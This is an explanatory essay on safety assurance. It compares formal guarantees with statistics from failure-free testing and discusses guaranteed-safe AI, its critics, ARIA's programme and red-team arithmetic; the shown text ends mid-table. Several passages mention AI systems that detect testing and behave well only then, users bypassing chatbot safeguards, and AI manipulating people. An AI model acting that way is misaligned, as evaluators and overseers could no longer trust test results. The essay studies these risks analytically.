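# Stated and Hidden Assumptions as Evidence That a System Is Safe

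## Two ways to argue that a system is safe

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow their methods. The evidence comes in two broad kinds. Engineers can describe the system and its surroundings mathematically, then prove or calculate that it meets a safety requirement. The result is a model-based guarantee, which is valid if the model's assumptions hold. They can also run the system many times, count the failures and estimate how often it is likely to fail in future. When failures are rare, the result is an empirical tail estimate, which is either an estimate of the failure rate or an upper bound on it.

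Both kinds of evidence depend on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the argument to work. An assumption is stated if the argument's author has written it down and hidden if nobody has. Advocates of model-based guarantees count their written assumptions as a strength, because auditors can examine them. Critics reply that a written list can give false confidence. The two sides disagree about how much such a list adds to the evidence that a system is safe.

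Developers usually set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe the main part of a safety case as a tree of claims, linked by arguments and supported by evidence. They judge the logic separately from the strength of the evidence, since a valid argument can start from a false premise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that engineers first designed safety cases for deterministic systems built to a specification, and that AI systems are fundamentally different. A simple vehicle can illustrate each kind of evidence.

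### A guarantee for a driverless shuttle

Imagine a driverless shuttle that carries people around a hospital site at 5 m/s (18 km/h). Its developers guarantee that it will stop before it hits anything its sensors can see 6 m ahead, provided that it detects the object within 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

The proof adds two distances. The shuttle covers 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m during the half second before the brakes act. A vehicle braking from speed v at a constant rate b travels v²/2b before it stops, which for the shuttle is 25/8, or about 3.1 m. The total is 5.6 m, so the shuttle stops with about 0.4 m to spare.

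Now suppose rain has made the road slippery and the shuttle can brake at only 2 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 6.25 m, and the total stopping distance rises to 8.75 m. The shuttle would still be moving at about 3.3 m/s when it reached the object. The proof is still correct, but its guarantee no longer applies because one of its conditions has failed. To stop within 6 m on that road, the shuttle would have to travel at less than 4 m/s.

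The shuttle can still stop in time when the guarantee is void. If it brakes at 3.6 m/s², for example, it does not meet the written condition but stops about 3 cm short of the object.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who argue that advanced AI systems will need guarantees of this general kind, divide them into three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the shuttle, it consists of the equations of motion, the half-second delay and the minimum braking rate.
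- The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the shuttle must come to rest before it reaches the object.
- The verifier is the procedure that checks the system against the specification, given the world model. Two lines of arithmetic do the job for the shuttle.

Proving that a real system is safe takes more than arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) verifies a broad class of controllers for wheeled robots using a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs. The paper models the robot's decisions together with its physical motion, and some versions of the model allow for errors in the sensors and brakes. Speeds, delays and braking rates are left as symbols, so one proof covers every permitted combination of values.

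For stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot never collides. For moving obstacles, they also had to assume an upper limit on the obstacle's speed. They then proved only that no collision happens while the robot is moving, so a person could still walk into it once it has stopped.

Their distinction exposes a gap in the shuttle's guarantee. The shuttle takes 1.75 s to stop. A pedestrian who walks towards it at 1.4 m/s covers about 2.5 m in that time, so the two need about 8.1 m between them, even on a dry road with good brakes. The developers never stated the assumption that the object does not approach the shuttle. They also left out any lag between the braking command and full braking force. A lag of a tenth of a second could increase the stopping distance by up to 0.5 m, which is more than the whole margin.

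A theorem prover alone would not have caught either omission, because it works on whatever model its users supply. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show that a model contains no faults of a given type, but it "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

### Three thousand trips without a collision

The shuttle's operator has different evidence, a record of 3,000 trips without a collision. Nobody needs to know the braking rate to use this record, but it does not show that the chance of a collision is zero.

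The usual tool for such records is the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. For 3,000 trips, the bound is about 3/3,000, or 1 collision in 1,000 trips.

The rule assumes that each trip has the same probability p of a collision and that the trips are independent. The probability of n trips without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For example, a shuttle with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision on each trip would have just under a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trips without one.

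Medical researchers use the same rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had a serious reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. The known risk with the old agent was 0.15%, so the absence of serious reactions in 167 patients could not show that the new agent was even as safe as the old one.

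For software that acts only when called on, such as a reactor shutdown system, engineers state the result as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when it has to act. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), claiming a pfd below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 demands without failure at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%. In the shuttle example, each trip counts as one demand.

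*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of driverless vehicles, explains that the "95%" in its classical sense means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound. To get that probability, an assessor needs a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test.

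When the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues found that one common prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, almost reproduces the rule of three. Other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral gave bounds from 1.8% down to nearly zero for the same 167 patients. An assessor who reports only the final probability leaves an important assumption, the choice of prior, unstated.

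The bound for the shuttle also allows fairly frequent collisions, since 1 in 1,000 trips is one every 20 days at 50 trips a day. Within its conditions, the guarantee rules out all collisions, but it covers only objects that the shuttle detects 6 m ahead. The trip record covers software crashes, worn brakes, wet roads and approaching pedestrians, in whatever mix occurred during the 3,000 trips, and the operator doesn't have to think of each hazard in advance.

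### What each argument needs

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, calls this mix of situations the operational profile and defines it as the set of probabilities of all the inputs a system will meet in a given range of uses. For the shuttle, the profile includes how often there is rain, darkness, a crowd or a delivery van across the path. The test result applies to future use only to the extent that the test trips had the same profile.

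Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the new profile be "identical" to the old one, and they illustrate why with software that has a hidden maintenance mode. When a rare combination of inputs switches this mode on, the software stops doing its critical job. Records from ordinary use never contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment sometimes sends it, the software will sometimes fail, even though the new profile matches the old one in every other respect.

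Coverage is the assumption that the tests sampled every kind of situation that matters in use. The operator can learn little about icy mornings from three thousand trips in a dry summer. (Software testers also use "coverage" for the share of a program's code that their tests have run.)

Stationarity is the assumption that the system and its conditions of use stay as they were when the data were gathered. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers update driverless vehicles during road testing and move them to new places, and that both changes affect how often failures occur. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a vehicle's record of a million safe miles might not predict its future safety if human drivers grew used to such vehicles and became more aggressive around them.

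Independence means that the outcome of one trip gives no information about the outcome of another, once the failure rate is known. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that repeatedly decides whether a vehicle should brake. One decision often affects the next, so they call the independence assumption "only approximate, at best".

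Someone or something, which engineers call the test oracle, must also decide whether each run counted as a failure. The shuttle's oracle might be an attendant's logbook, and an attendant might not notice a scrape against a bollard. The problem is subtler for the monitor in Salako and Muhammad's study, because a safe outcome after the monitor makes the vehicle brake does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a model that has its own assumptions.

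The table sets these conditions against what the developers and the operator actually wrote.

| Condition | Argument that needs it | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle travels at 5 m/s | Guarantee | Yes |
| Its sensors can see the object 6 m ahead | Guarantee | Yes |
| It detects the object within 0.5 s | Guarantee | Yes |
| It brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Guarantee | Yes |
| The object does not approach | Guarantee | No |
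| The brakes reach full force at once | Guarantee | No |
| Trips are independent | Trip record | In the rule of three, but not in the operator's claim |
| The shuttle and its conditions of use do not change (stationarity) | Trip record | No |
| Future trips have the same operational profile | Trip record | No |
| The trips included every kind of situation that matters (coverage) | Trip record | No |
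| The log caught every collision (test oracle) | Trip record | No |

Statistical arguments often leave out their assumptions, but the mathematics doesn't require them to. The operator could fill most of these gaps with a page of text. Ladkin and Littlewood want a safety case that uses statistics to document why the statistical conditions hold. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, already states one of these conditions. A clause quoted in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, calls for test data with the same distribution as real demands.

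### Four questions about an "explicit" assumption

People who call an assumption "explicit" may mean several things. It helps to ask four questions in turn.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system with no world model still embodies assumptions about the world, in its training data and its implementation. Partial disclosure of assumptions is also common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, describes one company that acknowledges its safety cases need many assumptions. The company's framework does not spell them out and refers readers to other work instead.

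**Could an outsider check it?** An inspector could measure the shuttle's braking on a wet road in an afternoon. The half-second detection limit is much harder to check, because it has to hold for a child in dark clothes at dusk as well as for a parked car. Whether an inspector can check the trip record depends on what the operator kept. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from records that count failures but don't list their types, even when they try to use those records cautiously.

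**Has anyone checked the assumption?** An assumption can be public for years without anyone reading it. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve one level of their ranking of world models for those that human experts have "fully audited", a stricter standard than being open to audit. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody has properly understood.

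Ladkin and Littlewood recount a case in which a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The developer had tried to avoid any such dependence and knew of none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. The assessors were able to find out that the assumption was false because the developer had stated it and an outsider could check it.

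Few models are true in every detail. The shuttle's proof, for example, assumes constant braking, which no real brake provides. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify their simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The assumption of constant braking at 4 m/s² is true enough if the real brakes always slow the shuttle at least that quickly.

An answer can also go out of date. Brakes that passed a test in July may fail it in November, when the tyres are worn and there are wet leaves on the road. For driverless vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend runtime monitors, components that check during operation whether the assumptions still hold and trigger a backup action if they do not. On the shuttle, a monitor could estimate the road's grip and keep the speed below 4 m/s when the grip is poor. Engineers can only monitor conditions they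 have thought of, so a monitor designed from the developers' written list would check the brakes but not whether a pedestrian is approaching.

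## The case for stating assumptions, and the replies

Dalrymple and colleagues make the fullest case for writing assumptions down in their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI". They want proof that a powerful AI system's outputs meet a safety specification, given a world model, before a developer puts the system to safety-critical use. Nobody has to understand how the system works inside, because a verifier checks each output and only those that pass are used.

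Their argument starts from a weakness of testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none is left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Any such evaluation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for advanced AI. A system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then, which would violate the assumption of coverage. Powerful AI will also change the world around it, so stationarity would not hold either.

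They accept that a world model also rests on assumptions. But they reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". They call the complaint that the world is too complex to model "fully general", meaning that it counts equally against every other approach to safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect their approach to make public oversight easier. They want AI to follow industries that use probabilistic safety assessment, where a developer has to set out every premise behind the claim that a system is safe enough, and the regulator can challenge any of them. They add that rivals who don't trust each other could check the same proof.

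### Six levels of world model

Some kinds of world model expose their assumptions more than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these kinds by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Where the assumptions are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | In the training data and the system's implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | In the simulator's learned parameters |
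| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | In the generated models, which people check only in part |
| 3 | One or more cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | In models that experts have read |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics | In those laws and the limits within which they hold |
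| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No assumptions about the surroundings |

A black-box simulator is a world model, but nobody can read its assumptions. The claim that assumptions are explicit therefore fits the upper levels much better than the lower ones.

Engineers can model a system's surroundings by hand when they know or control them, as they have for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be impossible for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, in which case a machine would have to learn the models. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Assumptions are therefore hardest to state for general-purpose AI, the kind of system that most worries them.

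The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, but it doesn't include a test of whether a developer has achieved this. The shuttle's developers could have sincerely believed that their model met this requirement and been wrong about the pedestrian.

### Proofs about symbols

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs are about systems of symbols, not the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not crash the software on the Perseverance Mars lander. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even a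 perfect proof about the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model, and that even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions. To predict precisely how a new virus will affect people, scientists would have to simulate years of activity in a body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes of activity in one unusually simple cell.

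Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with no backdoor or faulty part. An inspector might have to take it apart to find out. The shuttle's developers also assumed that the real machine matched its description, but they didn't write this assumption down.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a proposal nobody made, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can check an order against a list without simulating anyone's body. The reply is only partly right, because the same paper also proposes an AI system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Checking orders against a list is feasible because it guarantees less, and it assumes that the list includes every dangerous sequence.

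Both sides cite bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dickson points out that structural engineers treat their models' results as estimates, not guarantees. They can both be right, because modelling can make a structure far safer even when its results fall well short of proof.

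### Moving the problem

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues that proving a system safe relative to a world model only moves the original problem. The developer must then convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about whether it would, but still allows for formal verification as one method among several.

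Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier to solve. It is easier to find out how hard a shuttle brakes than to find out directly whether it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point about chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. But people invented chess and wrote down all its rules, and there is no such rule book for a hospital car park. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, the world model would have to include how people react to advice, and that model might well be harder to check than the chatbot.

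### A list that grew

Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* (2024), set out to show that proofs can be useful in the physical world. Under the plan, programmers verify the car's basic software, engineers establish how often its sensors fail, and the car drives by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formal rules about distances, speed and right of way.

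Manheim first wrote that if other cars obeyed the law or the same rules, these cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A reader replied that a car could also have an accident if it misjudged its braking distance on a slippery road or if its software misread the road's layout. The reader also complained that the rules barely dealt with pedestrians.

Manheim edited the post and marked the additions. The claim now also assumes that no pedestrian jumps out where there is no crossing, that nobody does anything else illegal that the car cannot avoid, and that no meteor or lightning hits the car. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "setting aside", and Manheim changed the post's title to match.

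The episode gives some support to each side. Strangers could find the gaps because Manheim had made a precise claim in public, and this is the kind of scrutiny Dalrymple and colleagues hope for. But nothing in the original proof indicated that Manheim's summary left anything out. A reader who sees five assumptions cannot tell from the list whether there should be a sixth. Manheim replied that slippery roads belong to traditional engineering analysis and failure rates. That part of the guarantee therefore depends on statistics.

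Manheim also changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents", which matters as much as the new assumptions because it narrows the safety specification. A car that hits someone who ran into the road can now count as safe if it followed the rules. Manheim defends this by arguing that no car can avoid everyone who jumps out, and that people judge human drivers the same way. But the change moved part of the difficulty from the world model to the meaning of "cause". Another reader asked, for example, who causes a crash on an icy road that the city should have salted.

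Dietterich proposed that researchers measure progress by how far they can shrink their assumptions. This works when one assumption is plainly weaker than another. For example, a guarantee that depends on braking of 3 m/s² is better than an otherwise identical one that depends on 4 m/s². The number of assumptions is a poor measure, since Manheim's post became more accurate when its list of assumptions grew.

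### Models that err on the safe side

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann grants that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49.

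A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. If the system is safe in every case the model allows, it is also safe in reality, because what really happens is one of those cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. The model would give a set of possible behaviours without predicting which one a person will choose, and the verifier would have to check them all.

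The shuttle's developers could repair their guarantee by allowing for a person who approaches at any speed up to w. At speed v, the shuttle takes 0.5 + v/4 seconds to stop and covers 0.5v + v²/8 metres. The person covers up to w(0.5 + v/4) metres in the same time. The shuttle stops before they meet if the two distances add up to less than its sensors' 6 m range. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed, rounded down here.

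| Fastest approach the model allows | Highest safe shuttle speed |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing still) | 5.2 m/s |
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 3.9 m/s |
| 3 m/s (jogging) | 2.8 m/s |
| 8 m/s (sprinting) | 0.7 m/s |

Nobody has to predict what any pedestrian will do, but the shuttle has to travel more slowly as a result. A shuttle that allows for sprinters would travel at half walking pace.

Ammann gives a similar answer to Dickson's virus example. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and see whether any pair lets the virus in. They would not need to simulate a body. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, so it errs on the safe side. But because it covers only how viruses enter cells, it would miss another danger Dickson had mentioned, that someone could use the gene-editing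 tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA.

Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments on Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be feasible without being vacuous, meaning so loose that they prove nothing useful. This is too harsh as a general claim. A shuttle that allows for joggers can still travel at 2.8 m/s, and Mitsch and colleagues proved useful results about robots by assuming only a limit on the obstacles' speed.

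The objection is much stronger when the model has to include people's minds. One reader asked Ammann how to over-approximate human psychology. Another suggested assuming that an AI cannot manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Ammann proposes accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

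Ammann proposes the method for fields with solid science behind them, such as running an electricity grid, and doubts that it could make a chatbot safe. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that it is needed. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that these are often different advocates.

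### Checking that the model is sound

Suppose a developer claims to have a sound over-approximation of a real system. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness by comparing two procedures. The first runs the real system for one step and then translates the result into the model's terms. The second translates the starting state into the model's terms and then runs the model for one step. The model is sound if the second procedure allows every result that the first can produce. In symbols, this is f;a ⪯ a;g, where f is the behaviour of the real system, g is the behaviour of the model, and a translates real states into the model's terms.

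To check this, an engineer needs f but can only write it down as another model. The engineer can prove that a simple model over-approximates a detailed one, but the detailed model then needs the same check. At level 4, this chain of checks ends with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues have good reason to trust those laws within known limits, but they expect the computation to be immense. For most engineering quantities, the chain ends much sooner, with measurement.

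The shuttle's minimum braking rate is one of these. Suppose the developers make 3,000 test stops and the shuttle never brakes more gently than 4 m/s². By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a weaker stop is 1 in 1,000. The bound applies only to stops under similar conditions, so the guarantee again assumes coverage and stationarity. It also depends on an empirical tail estimate, though of braking rather than collisions.

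The developers still benefit because they can test the brakes on a wet road with worn tyres and a full load of passengers, whereas an operator would have to wait for these conditions to coincide in service. The results then support the proof for every visible obstacle that the equations cover. But brake tests would never have shown that the equations left out moving pedestrians.

One of Ammann's examples shows that a model can be useful without being known to be sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers imitated the rubber with three extra springs, and the robot became good enough to beat most people. Ammann points out that nobody had proved how far the springs could differ from real rubber.

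For such cases Ammann adds a runtime monitor with a more cautious backup system. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but says they would be pointless if the developers had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this one has conditions, which the monitor checks. The criticism does show that the word "guarantee" leaves out a lot, because safety also depends on the monitor reacting in time and on the backup working in situations that the model got wrong.

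Ammann describes a design that relies less on the model. The advanced controller keeps control only while the backup could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead. On the shuttle, the verifier would repeatedly check that the brakes could still stop the vehicle in time. That check still depends on the assumed minimum braking rate.

### How far the general argument reaches

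Dalrymple and colleagues are right that every safety method needs assumptions, but a method that states its assumptions does not necessarily need fewer. Counting assumptions is of little use for comparing methods, because a single assumption can cover many conditions. The shuttle's guarantee depends on a handful of separate physical conditions, while the trip record depends mainly on future trips being like past ones. That one assumption covers weather, tyres, pedestrians and software updates.

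A stated assumption can still be false. The developer in Ladkin and Littlewood's account stated that the software did not depend on GPS, but it did. Modellers also have a reason to choose assumptions that make the proof easier, such as constant braking.

A proof also doesn't show that the list of assumptions is complete, although it helps. Users of a prover can't complete a proof that needs an unstated condition, so they have to state it. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, needed their speed limit to complete the proof for moving obstacles. But this works only for things that the model contains. If they had left moving obstacles out of the model, they could have completed the proof without the speed limit.

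Dalrymple and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. Even if people cannot have a guarantee without a world model, they can have good evidence of safety. The shuttle's trip record, for example, doesn't ensure safety, but it supports a bound on the collision rate without anyone having modelled a pedestrian.

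They offer two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. But someone still has to specify how uncertain the model is. The other is that an AI system has to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But the AI's model might be unreadable. It might also be too limited for a safety proof, which has to cover everything that could go wrong, because a planner needs only one plan that works.

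A real but smaller advantage remains. Written assumptions give critics specific claims to challenge, and a proof shows that the assumptions are sufficient for its conclusion within the model. Threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers, also states assumptions in writing, and a statistical argument can too.

### ARIA changes its programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a verified check on everything the AI does.

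In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing teams for the second phase of its machine-learning strand, which was to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so general AI systems would probably soon do that job. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the second phase into the tools for modelling and proof.

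The agency later dropped a planned round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Rapid progress proved that assumption false, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

Ammann took over as director and set out the new plan in a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). It attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and to a reduced chance of timely international agreement on a gatekeeper.

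None of these reasons is about whether world models can be accurate or complete. ARIA did not say that its teams had tried and failed to model physical systems, so critics cannot fairly call the change an admission that they were right.

The new focus suits proofs better. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for cybersecurity proposals (2026) limits the work to attacks that arrive as "bits through wires", and presents the routes for such attacks as bounded and, in principle, possible to describe completely. Few people would claim that about a physical setting such as a hospital car park. The call leaves out social engineering (tricking people), badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, which are leaks through things like power use. By the estimate ARIA cites, attacks that don't rely on tricking people or compromising suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost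 of cyberattacks, so most of the risk lies outside the proof, as with Dickson's Mars lander.

AI has also changed which part of the work is hard. Engineers took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system core of 9,300 lines. AI systems can now do much of the search for proofs, and a small checking program can confirm a proof regardless of who or what found it. No equivalent program can confirm that the assumptions are true. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier to produce, and wants tools that help people find the hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues stressed in 2024 that world models make assumptions explicit, but two years later the programme treats finding those assumptions as a research problem.

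In its cybersecurity call, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". It also warns that the specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may miss real attacks and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA therefore planned to hire an independent team of attackers to test every proved system. The developers would have six weeks to build and verify a system, and the attackers, who could watch the whole process, would then have a week to break it.

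## What failure-free tests show and what they take for granted

If ARIA's attackers spent their week on a proved system and failed to break it, that would be some evidence that the system was secure. The strength of the evidence would depend on how many separate attempts they made and how closely those attempts resembled real attacks. Assessors can account for the number of attempts with arithmetic, but they need assumptions to judge how realistic the attempts were. The same is true of any test that ends without a failure.

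### The number of tests

The rule of three gives a bound at 95% confidence, but assessors of critical systems often want 99%. Suppose an assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, each possible value p keeps a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that pfd would have produced such a record. Adding up the weights below a bound b and dividing by the total gives:

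P(pfd < b) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

For a bound of 1 in 1,000, this probability reaches 99% after 4,602 demands. The classical calculation uses n instead of n + 1 and needs 4,603, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one additional failure-free test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) also give the figure of 4,602 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They note that it assumes that the test oracle is perfect and that each test case is as likely to come up in the test as in real use.

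A claim ten times stronger needs ten times as many tests. Good systems can also fail such a test. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,602 demands.

### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years. But by the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to support the claim that a system meets the requirement, which would take about 340,000 years on a single copy.

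In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) set a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Software that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

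Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the way a program's failure rate falls as engineers fix its bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But no feasible test can confirm that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, their estimate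 of the system's failure rate would be about 300 times too low.

Experiments have shown that the assumption of independent failures can be badly wrong. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli credit such experiments with exposing a critical assumption that had gone unnoticed.

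Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar limit. If an assessor has no prior knowledge of a program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the assessor should therefore give even odds that it will last another 1,000. Strong prior evidence, such as earlier operation, would improve the odds, but a good development record helps less than one might hope. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its first eight projects, an assessor who started with no view should expect a 90% chance of success in the ninth.

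Driverless cars have a less demanding target, because human drivers crash much more often than aircraft systems fail. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, since they would cause about three deaths over that distance. To estimate such a death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

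Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the equivalent claim about injuries. A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars could also cover 275 million miles in six months at the same pace, but the public would already be riding in those cars. Engineers can reduce the mileage by using extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses, but this requires another assumption, about the shape of the distribution's tail.

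### A clean red-team result

Developers of language models do similar arithmetic on a smaller scale. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much an assessor's mind should change when the testers fail to do so.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model produces harm at an unacceptable rate p₁, and under the other at an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. For n independent prompts it is:

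Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.001 has a 59% chance of passing all of them, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence for either rate. An assessor who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the higher one a 44% chance after the model passed every prompt.

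Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a chosen factor. In the table, the acceptable rate is again assumed to be half the unacceptable one.

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
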